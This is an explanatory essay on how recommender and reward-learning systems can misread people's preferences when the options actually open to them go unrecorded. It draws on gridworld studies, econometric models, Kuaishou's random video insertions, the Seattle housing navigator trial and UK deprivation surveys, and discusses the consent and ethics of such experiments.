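Large ranking systems often have no randomness, so the same person in the same situation always gets the same list. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomness in users' clicks instead. It weights what happens after a click, such as a purchase, by how many times more likely the click would be under the new ranking. If a user would click an item with probability 0.2 in its old position and 0.48 under the new system, each purchase counts 2.4 times. The method needs good estimates of click probabilities, and it still can't evaluate an item that was never shown.

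Data logged under a fixed rule can sometimes still be used to estimate how people would respond to options they weren't shown. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) does this with cases near the point where a system switches from one action to another. If the course app hid late classes from everyone living more than ten kilometres away, the responses of women just inside that limit could help predict those of women just outside it. They would be much less informative about a woman forty kilometres away, who may have the fewest options. Random insertion avoids this problem by giving options a known propensity above zero.

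### The gridworld study of wrong menus

Robots that learn by watching people have no log of the menu each person chose from, so they have to assume what was on it. Freedman and colleagues introduced the question of what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their opening example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

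They sorted wrong menus into five classes. The letter A means that the best of all the options was really open to the person, and B means that it existed only on the robot's assumed menu. The number 1 means that the assumed menu leaves out some of her real options, 2 means that it adds options she didn't have, and 3 means that it does both. (B1 can't occur, because a menu that adds nothing can't contain a best option that she lacked.)

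The experiments took place in four gridworlds, which are simulated boards of 20 by 20 squares. A route had to cross the board to a goal while avoiding lava and wasting as few steps as possible. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on her menu. The robot then inferred what she valued, once using her real menu and once using the wrong one, and planned a route from each result. The regret is the difference in true reward between the two planned routes. Each class had six randomly generated pairs of menus on each board, for a total of 24 cases.

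| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Error in the assumed menu | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | leaves out real options | 0.040 |
| A2 | yes | adds options she lacked | −0.040 |
| A3 | yes | both | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | adds options she lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | no | both | 2.059 |

Negative regret means the wrong menu happened to help by making the robot more confident of something true. Swapping the two menus in an A1 case produces an A2 case, and the person demonstrates the same route either way, so the two errors produce regrets of equal size and opposite sign.

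The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong menu often made no difference to the route. In B3, the worst case had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of that class's mean. The study is therefore better evidence that very high regret is possible in B3 than of how common it is.

A learner judges a choice by comparing it with the options it assumes the person rejected. In B3, the robot's menu adds better routes that the person couldn't take and omits worse routes that she rejected, so the route she chose can be the worst one on it. In one case, she had only poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. On the robot's menu, that route was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted long routes and lava. In B2, the robot's menu keeps all her real options. If she had at least two, the menu includes something worse than her choice, which gives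 the robot some evidence of her real preferences.

### Is a larger assumed menu safer?

Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large menu, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But if the assumed menu includes an option the person didn't have, that option looks like one she rejected, which is the error a system meant to serve freedom has to avoid.

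Suppose a woman wants to learn bookkeeping. An evening course is worth 2 to her, a library book 0 and doing nothing −2. The AI learner starts with even odds between this and the opposite hypothesis, that she would rather not study. Under that hypothesis, the values are −2, 0 and 2. She can't afford the course. β is 1.

| Her real menu | What she does | Menu the learner assumes | Belief that she wants to learn |
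|---|---|---|---|
| book, nothing | borrows the book | book, nothing (correct) | 0.881 |
| book, nothing | borrows the book | course, book (B3) | 0.119 |
| book, nothing | borrows the book | course, book, nothing (B2) | 0.5 |
| nothing | nothing | nothing (correct) | 0.5 |
| nothing | nothing | course, book, nothing (B2) | 0.018 |

While she can still borrow the book, the advice is half right. Moving from the B3 menu to the full menu stops the learner from inferring the opposite of the truth, but it also discards what her choice showed. All of the improvement comes from adding "nothing", an option she had and rejected, while adding the course, which she didn't have, only makes the inference worse.

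If the library closes too, the largest menu gives the worst answer in the table. The argument that B2 is mild requires the person to have had at least two options, because someone with one option has nothing worse to turn down. In the peanut example, the shopper effectively had one packet to choose from, but the robot assumed two and learned the reverse of what she presumably wanted. Freedman and colleagues also built a fifth gridworld to imitate a realistic human bias, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal and the robot assumed a larger menu. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average.

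Assuming a larger menu is therefore reasonable when the person could have had what she most wanted, because she would have turned down the added options anyway. This may be the case when a robot watches someone cook in her own well-stocked kitchen. Assuming a larger menu is also better than leaving out options she had. But the assumption fails when she lacked the option she would have taken. Anyone in that situation falls into class B by definition, so the reassuring A2 results don't apply to the people whose freedom is most in question. A builder with a log should include every option the person had, including doing nothing, and exclude any option the log shows she did not have. If it is unclear whether she had an option, the builder should assign a probability that she did.

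### Later work in reward learning

The gridworld study is several years old, and no direct successor appears to have tested learners on unknown menus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes the study's findings alongside a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate. They showed that a learner that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any error in its model of them, while one that uses the standard choice model can tolerate several specific kinds. A wrong menu can still cause harm under the standard model, as the table above shows.

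In other work, the designer sets the menu. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the size of the choice set among the decisions to make when collecting feedback. A larger set can make each answer more informative, but answers may be biased if the set doesn't match what the person really wants. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies a related problem, in which people have mistaken beliefs about their surroundings, and finds that a learner can still recover what they value. The researchers present the two options in each choice, so the menus are known.

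When feedback comes without a visible menu, researchers still assume one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) sets the menu for a demonstration to every action in every state, so an action the demonstrator physically couldn't perform would count as one she declined. Assuming one exact menu is very strict, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the general trade-off. A stricter assumption about how feedback relates to preferences leaves fewer possibilities open. This reduces the error a designer can measure but increases the error from a wrong assumption, which the designer can't measure.

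### Inferring a menu nobody recorded

Behaviour contains some clues about missing options. In the forced-choice example, the system that was unsure of the person's menu treated it as a fresh coin toss between {A} and {A, B} each time. But if she lacks B because she can't afford it, she will probably lack it next week too. Suppose the system still starts with even odds but now assumes that her menu stays the same.

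| Times she took A | Belief that she prefers A, menu drawn afresh each time | Belief that she prefers A, same menu throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.562 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.519 |

With a lasting menu, the belief peaks at 0.636 after two choices and then falls back towards 0.5. In the standard choice model, people sometimes pick the option they like less, so someone who prefers A by 2 and can choose either would still take B about one time in eight. If she never does, B was probably not available. A system that keeps track of individuals should therefore treat obstacles as lasting unless it has evidence that they change.

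The inference works only because the example limits how strongly she can prefer A. Someone who preferred A by 10 would almost never take B either. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove a general version of this for consumers whose limited menus stay the same when prices and incomes change. Any such group makes exactly the same choices as a hypothetical group with full menus whose members value the missing options below everything else, so the two groups can't be told apart from purchase data, however much is collected.

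This helps with their own purpose, measuring how much a tax or subsidy costs or benefits people. A woman who never considered a certain car loses nothing when its price rises, and neither does a woman who considered it and ranked it last. But for judging freedom, the two women are as different as Sen's fasting person and starving person. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that the problem calls for either restrictions on the model or richer data. Menu logs provide such data. Without them, according to Barseghyan and colleagues, researchers usually rely on outside information about menus, on some variables that affect only menus and others that affect only preferences, or on the assumption that menus and preferences are unrelated.

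Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way to get by with fewer of these restrictions when something makes menus change. Economists call the options a buyer actually weighs up her consideration set. In one version of their model, people keep their current insurance plan without thinking unless its price prompts them to look at all the alternatives. Under full consideration, standard models predict symmetry, meaning that raising the price of the current plan by a dollar moves as many people to rival j as raising j's price would move to the current plan. If the current plan's price has a bigger effect, the excess comes from people who have started to pay attention:

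∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (1 / sⱼ) × (∂sⱼ / ∂p₀ − ∂s₀ / ∂pⱼ)

μ is the share of people who consider everything, s₀ and sⱼ are the market shares of the current plan and the rival, and p₀ and pⱼ are their prices. Suppose the rival has 10% of the market. A $100 rise in the current plan's price adds three percentage points to that share, while a $100 rise in the rival's price adds only one point to the current plan's. The formula gives (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.1, or 0.2, so the number of people paying attention grows by roughly a fifth. This gives only the change in attention. To get its level, the model assumes that everyone would look around if the price rose far enough.

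The Yale experiment tested a related version, in which each good has its own chance of being on the menu. Using only the choices and prices, two ways of fitting the model estimated the effect of price on preferences at −0.196 and −0.157, close to the −0.173 estimated using the actual menus. They also came close to the rule that decided which goods appeared, but their estimates for individual goods were much rougher. The researchers had generated the menus with the same kind of rule that the model assumes, and real obstacles may not follow it.

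The method also needs the hidden causes of attention and of preference to be unrelated, which is doubtful if people stop wanting what they have long been unable to get. Bhattacharya and Martin add that the symmetry test can go wrong in both directions. When spending power affects what people choose, price effects can be asymmetric even though everyone considers every option. And if a menu is limited but never changes, the asymmetry may not appear. If a woman can't get to a course because no bus runs at night, she can't take it at any fee, so varying the fee would not reveal the obstacle.

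A very large subsidy might show how many people lack an option. Bhattacharya and Martin point out that if a subsidy makes an option better than every alternative for almost everyone, the share who still don't take it is the share who never had it on their menus. If a city paid people generously to attend the bookkeeping course and 70% came, about 30% were either unaware of it or unable to attend. This figure would leave out people who had been kept away only by money, because the subsidy removes that obstacle.

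### Separating what women chose from what they could do

Andreassen and Di Tommaso (2018), in *Estimating capabilities with random scale models. Women's freedom of movement*, applied the same idea directly to Sen's capabilities. They wanted to know how many Italian women did little outside the home because they preferred to, and how many because something stopped them. Their model combines two probabilities:

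Q(j) = Σ P(j | C) × r(C), where the sum runs over every possible capability set C

Q(j) is the probability of observing a woman at activity level j. P(j | C) is the probability that she would choose that level if her capability set were C, and it follows the standard choice formula. r(C) is the restriction probability, the chance that C is the set she has.

The data came from a 2006 national survey on violence against women, with a sample of 17,350 women aged 26 to 65 who had partners. Andreassen and Di Tommaso counted how many of eight activities each woman took part in, including driving, meeting friends, sport and going out in the evening. About 26% did two or fewer, 20% did three and 54% did four or more. In the model, a woman's capability set could limit her to two activities, limit her to three, or leave her free to do as many as she liked. Women who did four or more must have been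 free, but a woman who did two could have had any of the three sets.

The model can separate what a woman wants to do from what she is able to do only if some characteristics affect one and not the other. Andreassen and Di Tommaso assumed that a woman's age and education affect what she wants to do, and that her partner's education, the age gap between them, the region she lives in and violence by her partner affect only what she is able to do. Health and paid work could belong in either group, so they tried both placements.

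| | Health and work affect what she can do | Health and work affect what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to two activities | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Limited to three activities | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| Restricted in total | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Would move up to four or more if free | 16.6% | 15.4% |

The total is fairly stable at about a quarter of women, but the number in the most restricted group falls by more than two thirds when two characteristics change sides. Although the first version fits the data slightly better, Andreassen and Di Tommaso say the choice between the two has to rest on information from outside the data.

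Some other assumptions are also open to question. A university degree raised the probability of doing four or more activities by 29 percentage points in the first version, and the model treats all of this as a difference in what women want. But the survey had no data on income or children, and Andreassen and Di Tommaso acknowledge that education may partly stand in for income. If so, the model counts some women who couldn't afford to go out as women who preferred to stay in.

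A learner could use restriction probabilities instead of giving each menu even odds. The first version's estimates of being restricted range from 6.6% to 53.7% for different kinds of women. In the forced-choice example, with A as staying in and B as going out, seeing a woman stay home one evening would raise the learner's probability that she prefers staying in from 0.5 to 0.83 at the lowest estimate and to 0.61 at the highest. But the profile with the lowest estimate includes a physically or sexually violent partner, because women who reported such violence were slightly more active on average. Andreassen and Di Tommaso warn against reading this as cause and effect. But a learner that applied the estimates to individuals would treat staying home as especially good evidence of what a woman wants when her partner is violent.

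## Widening choice at random

Every method for inferring an unrecorded menu depends on assumptions that behavioural data can't confirm. An experimenter can get the missing evidence by giving an extra option to people picked at random and counting how many use it. If they use it more often than similar people who weren't given it, some of the people in the second group lacked an option they would have used.

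### Why chance has to do the picking

People who get an option usually differ from those who don't, so giving some people more options and watching what they do isn't enough. In *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Ma and Li (2023) compare showing a user an item to giving a patient a treatment.

For a fair comparison, the data have to meet a condition called unconfoundedness:

r(shown) ⊥ shown

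Here r(shown) is the rating a person would give an item if they saw it, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". What people would think of an item must be unrelated to whether they saw it. Recommenders are designed to show people things they will like, which breaks this condition. A lottery satisfies it because the draw doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, income or journey home. Two large groups drawn by lot will therefore be much alike in all of these, including any that nobody measured.

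### The take-up comparison

Suppose the course app has 1,000 users who might take a bookkeeping course that costs money and ends after the last bus. The app picks 500 of them at random and offers them a free place and a lift home. The other 500 see the course as usual. After three months, 150 of those who got the offer have enrolled (30%), compared with 25 of the others (5%).

The gap is 25 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, since another draw would have put different people in each group. The usual 95% margin of error is

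margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

where p₁ and p₀ are the take-up rates with and without the offer, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups. With these numbers it comes to 0.044. The gap is therefore 25 points, give or take about 4.4.

The gap equals the share of users who would enrol only with the offer minus the share who would enrol only without it. The offer might put a few people off, perhaps because a free place feels like charity. If it puts nobody off, 25% of users would enrol only with the offer. If it puts off everyone who would have enrolled without it, the figure is 30%, and it can't be higher because only 30% of the offer group enrolled.

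Of the 500 people in the comparison group, 475 didn't enrol. If we ignore chance differences between the groups, at least 125 of those 475 would have taken the course if it had been free and they had been able to get home. A system that counted all 475 as refusals would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

The comparison gives a probability for the whole group but doesn't identify those people. A learner can use that probability when it is unsure whether someone really had the course as an option. Estimates for smaller groups are much rougher. If 50 people in each group lived far from a bus route and enrolled at the same rates, the margin of error for them would be 14 points.

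The calculation also makes some assumptions:

- It includes everyone in each group, even people who never opened the message. Those who read an offer are probably keener than average, and the experimenter can't pick out the equally keen people in the comparison group.
- One person's offer doesn't change another person's options. If the course had only 160 places, the offer group might fill most of them, which would push down enrolment in the comparison group and exaggerate the gap.
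- The offer removes an obstacle and doesn't add a reward. If the app paid people $500 to enrol, many would come who had no wish to learn bookkeeping, and the gap would no longer measure something they lacked.

The result doesn't explain why 350 people, 70% of the offer group, didn't enrol. Some don't want to learn bookkeeping. Others may have missed the message, doubted that the offer was genuine, or had children to look after in the evening. The experiment removed two obstacles and gives no information about the rest. A learner that scored all 350 as refusals would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale. The 30% enrolment rate is best read as a minimum for the share who would enrol if nothing stood in their way. To learn more, the experimenter has to remove more obstacles.

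### Random insertion at Kuaishou

The cheapest experiment changes only what appears on the screen. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe one of the largest such experiments with public data. It ran on Kuaishou, the app behind RecFlow, from 22 April to 8 May 2022. The researchers picked more than 200,000 users at random and drew up a pool of 7,583 videos, after removing advertisements and other spam. Each time the app recommended a list of videos to one of these users, there was a fixed probability that it would replace a randomly chosen video in the list with one drawn uniformly at random from the pool.

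They then dropped users who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which left 27,285 people and 1,186,059 insertions. The dataset records twelve kinds of response, including viewing time, likes and "hate". Earlier datasets of this kind were much smaller or less detailed. In one, 290 people rated 16 random items each. Another had millions of random displays but only 80 items and no user identifiers, so nobody can follow a person from one choice to the next.

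In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (November 2026) audited the data and compared random insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The mean watch ratio, the share of a video's length that a user watched, capped at one, was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random insertions.

The two sets of viewings involved the same users and videos but paired them differently, because normal serving sends each video to people who the system predicts will like it. Zhang and colleagues add that the viewings may also differ in time, position, context and the user's state of mind, so they are not matched trials. The comparison therefore does not establish that the recommender was already showing people what they wanted, or that they lacked very little.

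A mean can also hide missing options. Suppose one random video in a hundred was what a user had been missing, and she watched it to the end. That would raise her average by at most 0.01. With about 43 insertions per user, she would have only a 35% chance of seeing even one such video. A builder looking for unmet wants should examine the individual random items that people watched, saved or followed up, then show those people more of the same kind to check that the response wasn't a fluke.

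In the part of the app that the audit covers, the 12,472 users saw 1,788 pool videos only because of random insertions. Normal serving didn't show those videos to any of them during the experiment.

The data are more informative about kinds of video than about individual people, since each video was inserted about 156 times on average. Zhang and colleagues ranked 38 content categories, as a company might when deciding what to promote. Rankings by watch ratio were fairly similar in the ordinary logs and the random data (a rank correlation of 0.78), but for rankings by clicks the correlation was only 0.44.

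They also tested whether a short period of random insertion can correct later logs. They measured the gap between ordinary and random viewing in each category over the first nine days, then used it to adjust the ordinary figures for the next eight. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025, a large improvement, but the test covered only one app over adjacent weeks. A separate test of a different adjustment found no reliable improvement in choosing the best categories.

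Both studies left out people who matter for a system meant to serve freedom. The audit excluded about half of the users because their ordinary recommendations in the data covered fewer than five categories. Users whose recommendations cover only two categories may have the fewest options to choose from.

The released data also omit the foregone alternative, which here is the video that each random insertion replaced, along with its position in the list. A researcher can find out that someone watched a random video to the end but not whether she would have preferred the one it replaced. Gao and colleagues also kept the insertion probability secret to protect Kuaishou's recommendation strategy, so outsiders can't calculate exact propensities. A builder who runs such an experiment should add four fields to the option record: a flag for random items, the probability of insertion, the pool, and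 the replaced item with its position.

### Removing obstacles in Seattle

A new item on the screen doesn't help someone who can't afford it or get to it. Testing for those obstacles requires removing them, which a housing experiment in and around Seattle did on a large scale.

The US government gives some low-income families a voucher that pays much of their rent, but they have to find a landlord who will accept it. Few voucher families in the area lived in "high-opportunity" neighbourhoods, where children from poor homes have historically gone on to earn more as adults. Yet many of these neighbourhoods had rents similar to those where the families already lived. Either the families preferred to live elsewhere, or something was stopping them.

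Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024), in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, tested this with 712 families in two phases. All the families had a child under 15 and had reached the top of the waiting list for a voucher. In the first phase, a lottery divided 425 families into two groups. Both received the same voucher and could use it anywhere in the area. One group also had help from a "navigator", who spent about six hours with each family. Navigators helped families explain a poor credit record, looked for homes, talked to landlords and paid deposits and fees where needed. This help was available only for moves to high-opportunity neighbourhoods and cost about $2,670 per family.

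With help, 53.2% of families moved to a high-opportunity neighbourhood, compared with 15.4% without it. The gap is 37.8 percentage points, give or take about 8. Almost the same share of each group found a home somewhere (87.3% and 86.8%), so the programme changed where families lived, not whether they could use the voucher. There was no sign that helped families had taken homes from the others, since the rate among families without help was slightly higher than the 11.6% of earlier years.

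The second phase separated the parts of the programme. A lottery put 287 families into four groups:

| What families received | Extra cost per family | Moved to a high-opportunity neighbourhood | Gap from control group, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard service (control group) | none | 12.5% | |
| Information and money | $340 | 21.4% | 8.9 points ± 12.5 |
| Information, money and limited help | $630 | 26.3% | 13.8 points ± 12.7 |
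| Full programme | $2,690 | 53.3% | 40.8 points ± 13.5 |

These results show how badly an observer can misjudge why people decline an offer. Nearly 79% of the families who received information and money didn't move to a high-opportunity neighbourhood. The full programme moved a further 32% of families, so many of those who didn't move with only information and money must have faced some other obstacle. If the experiment had tested only that offer, an observer would naturally have concluded that these families preferred to live elsewhere, since they knew about the neighbourhoods and could pay the moving costs.

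Bergman and colleagues used 251 long interviews to find out what made it hard for families to move. Families described bad credit records, repeated rejections, landlords who were wary of vouchers, and too little time to search. One couple who received limited help had spent between $300 and $500 on application fees and still had nowhere to live. Of the families who moved to a high-opportunity neighbourhood in the first phase, 47% found their home through a landlord whom a navigator had contacted. Fewer than 3% said the programme mainly helped by telling them that such neighbourhoods existed.

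### What Seattle implies about past choices

Suppose a learner uses the standard choice model, with β set to 1, and treats each family that found a home as having chosen between a high-opportunity neighbourhood and another one. It would then wrongly estimate the difference in value between the two as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the shares of families that chose them.

| Families the learner observes | Chose a high-opportunity neighbourhood | Inferred value of a high-opportunity neighbourhood, relative to others |
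|---|---|---|
| Control group | 17.8% | −1.53 |
| Full programme | 61.0% | +0.45 |

The sign changes even though the lottery gave the two groups similar tastes. A learner trained on the control group would infer that families like these prefer low-opportunity neighbourhoods, and a housing app built on that inference would show them only those neighbourhoods. Bergman and colleagues point out that economists' models of neighbourhood choice, when they leave out such obstacles, likewise imply that poorer families strongly prefer poorer areas.

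Another possible explanation is that most families were nearly indifferent, so a little help was enough to change their choice. Bergman and colleagues reply that money should then have changed it too. The financial support was worth about $1,090 for a typical move, or nearly a month's income, yet information and money together had little effect. Families in the programme were also more likely to be "very satisfied" with their new neighbourhood (64.2% against 45.5%). This evidence is weaker because it comes from only 130 families and the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

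Families' earlier answers were not much of a guide either. Before the lottery, the researchers asked families how they felt about moving to areas with many high-opportunity neighbourhoods. In the control group, 17.9% of those who felt good about it made such a move, compared with 9.1% of the rest. With help, the figure was 53.4% whether or not families had felt good about moving. Some of the reluctant families may have stopped wanting what they thought they couldn't have, which is an adaptive preference.

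The +0.45 reflects more than the families' preferences, because navigators encouraged them to consider particular neighbourhoods and help was available only there. A family that wanted help moving closer to relatives in another part of the city didn't get it. The experiment is strong evidence that the control group's choices did not reveal what those families wanted, but weaker evidence of exactly how much they valued each neighbourhood.

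A larger trial suggests that the result isn't peculiar to Seattle. *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report* (Lubell, Gubits and colleagues, 2024) gives early findings from a similar programme that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set up in eight regions. Among the first 596 families, almost 24% of those who received help moved to an opportunity area within a year, compared with 4% of those who didn't. The gap is about half the size of Seattle's. One reason may be that the vast majority of participants already held vouchers (Lubell, Gubits and colleagues, 2025), whereas the Seattle families had just received theirs and had to find a home where they could use them.

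### Choices in designing an experiment

A designer first has to decide what to randomize, and the answer depends on which obstacle they suspect.

| What the designer randomizes | What take-up then shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Whether people would use an option if the system showed it | Kuaishou's random videos |
| Price or money | Whether they would use it if they could afford it | A free place on the evening course |
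| Help | Whether they would use it if someone dealt with the other obstacles | Seattle's navigators |

Testing only the cheapest of these is risky, because a weak result may mean that the designer removed the wrong obstacle. Seattle's researchers sensibly tested everything together first and separated the parts afterwards. If the whole package had failed, testing the parts would have had little point, and if they had started with information and money, they might have given up. A course app could similarly offer some users a free place, transport and childcare together, and find out later which of them mattered.

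A discount on a course widens one option, so it shows only whether price kept people from that course. Unrestricted cash can widen many options at once. *Baby's First Years*, a US trial, gave 1,000 mothers of newborns either $333 or $20 a month, assigned at random, to spend as they liked. *How Do Cash Transfers Shape Where Low-Income Families Live?*, from the Duke University research institute DUPRI, describes a new study that links the addresses of 578 of the mothers to crime figures, to see whether the larger sum led families to move to safer neighbourhoods. With unrestricted cash, the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance which option people lacked, but does have to measure the right outcomes to find the effect.

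The designer must also choose who takes part. A lottery among all users gives a representative sample of them, but most of the people it selects already have plenty of options. The designer can instead give people with few options a higher chance of receiving the extra one, provided the log records each person's chance so that propensity weighting can correct for the difference. Both methods leave out people who never use the app.

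The lottery can pick people or occasions. Kuaishou drew lots for each list of videos, so every user saw both ordinary and random ones. This produces a lot of data from few people and works for quick reactions to single items. But a random cookery video may make someone more interested in cookery and change how she responds to the next day's ordinary recommendations, in which case the two kinds of viewing are no longer separate. Seattle assigned each family to one group for the whole trial. That takes more people, but it is the only way to find out what happens when someone has an option for a long time.

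The experiment's length depends on how long people need to use the option. Seventeen days may be enough for short videos. Seattle's families usually had four to eight months to use a voucher, and the researchers then followed them for about three years. Long trials are also vulnerable to changes of plan. According to the Metropolitan Council, a Minnesota regional agency taking part in the eight-region trial, HUD decided to end enrolment and data collection on 30 June 2026 instead of in April 2028, although families will continue to receive help until October 2028.

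### What take-up misses or distorts

An experiment tests only the options that someone thought to add. Kuaishou's pool held 7,583 videos, but over about a month the app recommended 32 million different videos to the same users. In Seattle, the researchers chose which neighbourhoods counted as high-opportunity. If most people ignore an added option, they may still lack something else that nobody included. A video app can reduce this problem by drawing from its whole catalogue, after filtering out harmful material, but it then shows each video even less often.

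People may try something because it is new, or because a friendly person has put effort into helping them, and this can make take-up too high. The best check is to see what happens later. Among families who still held vouchers three years after the first phase, 58.6% of the helped group lived in a high-opportunity neighbourhood, compared with 22.4% of the control group. The gap had narrowed only from 44 points to 36.

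This is good evidence that most families didn't regret the move. But some may have stayed because moving again is hard and the navigators' help ended two weeks after they moved in. Staying therefore doesn't prove that families preferred their new homes, just as the control group's addresses don't prove that those families preferred where they lived. The satisfaction survey helps address this problem. Among families interviewed at least 280 days after moving, 71% of the helped group were very satisfied, compared with 42% of the control group.

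Old habits have the opposite effect. Someone who has scrolled past course listings for years because the courses were too expensive may scroll past a free one. Many of the Seattle families had moved in a hurry after an eviction or a family crisis, and had little experience of choosing a neighbourhood. They also expected landlords in better areas to turn them down. Navigators changed that expectation by calling landlords themselves, whereas an offer on a screen would probably have done little to change it.

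Brief trials also miss wants that take time to develop. A person may not care for one random video about welding, yet enjoy the subject after seeing ten. Kuaishou drew each random video independently, which is good for measuring first reactions but rarely shows anyone enough of one unfamiliar subject to develop a taste for it. A builder who suspects that a want takes time to form should randomly assign people to a subject for several weeks and record whether their responses change.

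Random items are usually worse than the ones they replace. In *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain that showing people random items harms both their experience and the platform's revenue, so companies have to limit it to a small share of traffic. The Kuaishou figures give a rough idea of the loss. If random items really lowered the watch ratio from 0.336 to 0.133, replacing one video in a hundred would lower the overall average to 0.334, and replacing one in ten would lower it to 0.316.

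Such a small sample can still be useful in training. Liu and colleagues describe several ways to combine it with a much larger ordinary log. Developers can use the random data to estimate how much weight each ordinary observation should get, or to predict responses missing from the ordinary log. They can also train one model on each dataset and penalize differences between the two models' parameters or predictions. In each method, a few random observations influence what the system learns about many people, and so do any errors in those observations.

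Helping people take up an option costs more than displaying it. The Seattle programme's $2,670 was only the initial cost. Families also moved to more expensive homes, which added about $17,600 in voucher payments per family over seven years. Bergman and colleagues estimate that every dollar of government spending on the programme raised incomes by $1.35, but they warn that the effects could change if many more families moved. An experiment on a few hundred people shows only how an extra option affects those people. For example, offering a course with thirty places can't show what would happen if a whole city wanted to enrol.

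### Consent

Kuaishou inserted its random videos "without user awareness", as Gao and colleagues put it, to record genuine reactions. The argument for this is that the app already decides what people see without asking about each video, and one dull clip among hundreds does little harm. But a recommender's users can usually at least assume that the videos they see were chosen to suit them, which is false for random ones. The results may also reveal wants that a person has not told anyone about.

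A middle course is to ask for general consent. The app can tell users that a small share of what they see is random, explain why and let them turn it off, without marking the random items as they appear. Most reactions should then stay natural.

In Seattle, the researchers asked for consent before the lottery, and the ethics boards of three institutions approved the study. If researchers ask afterwards, families who learn that they will get no help may refuse more often than the others, and the groups will no longer be alike. About 90% of eligible families agreed, compared with 77% of those whose main language wasn't English. Those families may face more obstacles than most, so asking for consent can reduce the share of participants whom researchers most need to hear from. A builder should ask in people's own languages and keep a count of who declined.

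### Withholding a helpful option

A control group also leaves some people without something that would have helped them, sometimes a great deal, and consent doesn't fully answer that objection. Bergman and colleagues estimate that moving to a high-opportunity neighbourhood at birth and growing up there raises a child's lifetime household income by about $212,000.

One reply is that nobody knew beforehand whether the help would work. A trial in Chicago had offered voucher families $500 and some light counselling, and it made no difference to where they moved. The control group in Seattle also lost nothing, since those families kept their vouchers and the standard service. And with only four navigators, the programme couldn't help everyone. Drawing lots is at least as fair in that case as serving whoever asks first, and the housing authorities already used a lottery to assign places on the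 voucher waiting list.

These replies are less convincing for the second phase, which was meant to explain why the programme had worked. Three quarters of the families then received less than the full version. The justification is that a version costing $630 could reach four times as many families for the same money, if it worked as well. It didn't, and knowing that may keep other cities from adopting a cheap programme that does little. But this benefits later families rather than those who received less, so it can't replace their consent.

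Scarcity is rarely a good reason to withhold an option in software, because showing a course to one more person costs almost nothing. The other reason is real uncertainty about whether the option helps, and that shrinks as results come in. With only 100 people per group, the invented course experiment would have found a gap of 25 points, give or take about 10. That is enough to establish that people lacked something, and 400 fewer people would have gone without the offer.

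A builder can decide in advance what result will end the experiment, after which everyone gets the option. The rule has to allow for repeated checking, since someone who looks at the figures every day will eventually see a large gap between the groups by chance. The builder can also give everyone the option but draw lots for the starting dates, then compare people who already have it with those still waiting. Nobody goes without permanently, but the comparison ends when the last group starts, so it will miss effects that take years to appear.

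## Asking people what they wanted but lacked

The invented course trial could not show why 350 people didn't take up a free place and a lift home. A builder could ask them. Researchers who measure poverty have worked on how to ask such questions since the 1980s. They face the same problem as people who build recommenders, because a family without a car may be unable to pay for one or may have no use for one.

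### How the UK deprivation survey works

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts people in "material deprivation", which means going without things that are necessary for a minimum acceptable standard of living. The data come from a yearly household survey, the Family Resources Survey. DWP's *Update to measures using material deprivation for households below average income* (2025) describes the questions and methods it adopted for the year ending in March 2024. The procedure has four steps:

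1. Interviewers go through a list of items and ask whether the person or household has each one. Eleven items concern the whole household, such as a damp-free home. The others depend on age, so pensioners answer eight more, on things like dental appointments and going out at least once a month.
2. After finishing the list, interviewers go back to the items the person lacks and ask why. People can give more than one reason.
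3. Analysts keep only the highest-ranked reason for each item.
4. They count the items each person lacks. Children and pensioners count as deprived if they lack four or more, and working-age adults if they lack five or more.

The reasons rank as follows:

1. no money for it;
2. not a priority on the person's current income;
3. health or disability prevents it;
4. another reason;
5. the person does not want or need it;
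6. it is not relevant to them.

Interviewers ask all the "do you have it" questions first because someone who notices that every "no" brings another question has a reason to start answering "yes" to finish sooner. Separating the two steps also helps with embarrassment, since earlier research had found that pensioners were reluctant to say they couldn't afford something. The second reason on the list may also help, because a person who wouldn't admit to having no money may still agree that something isn't a priority on her income.

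### Three ways to count a lack

Having asked for reasons, analysts must decide which of them make a missing item a deprivation. DWP distinguishes three definitions:

- **Simple absence** counts everyone who lacks the item, whatever the reason.
- **Financial constrained lack** counts only people who give one of the first two reasons, which concern money.
- **Wider constrained lack** also counts people who are prevented by health or disability, or who give "another reason".

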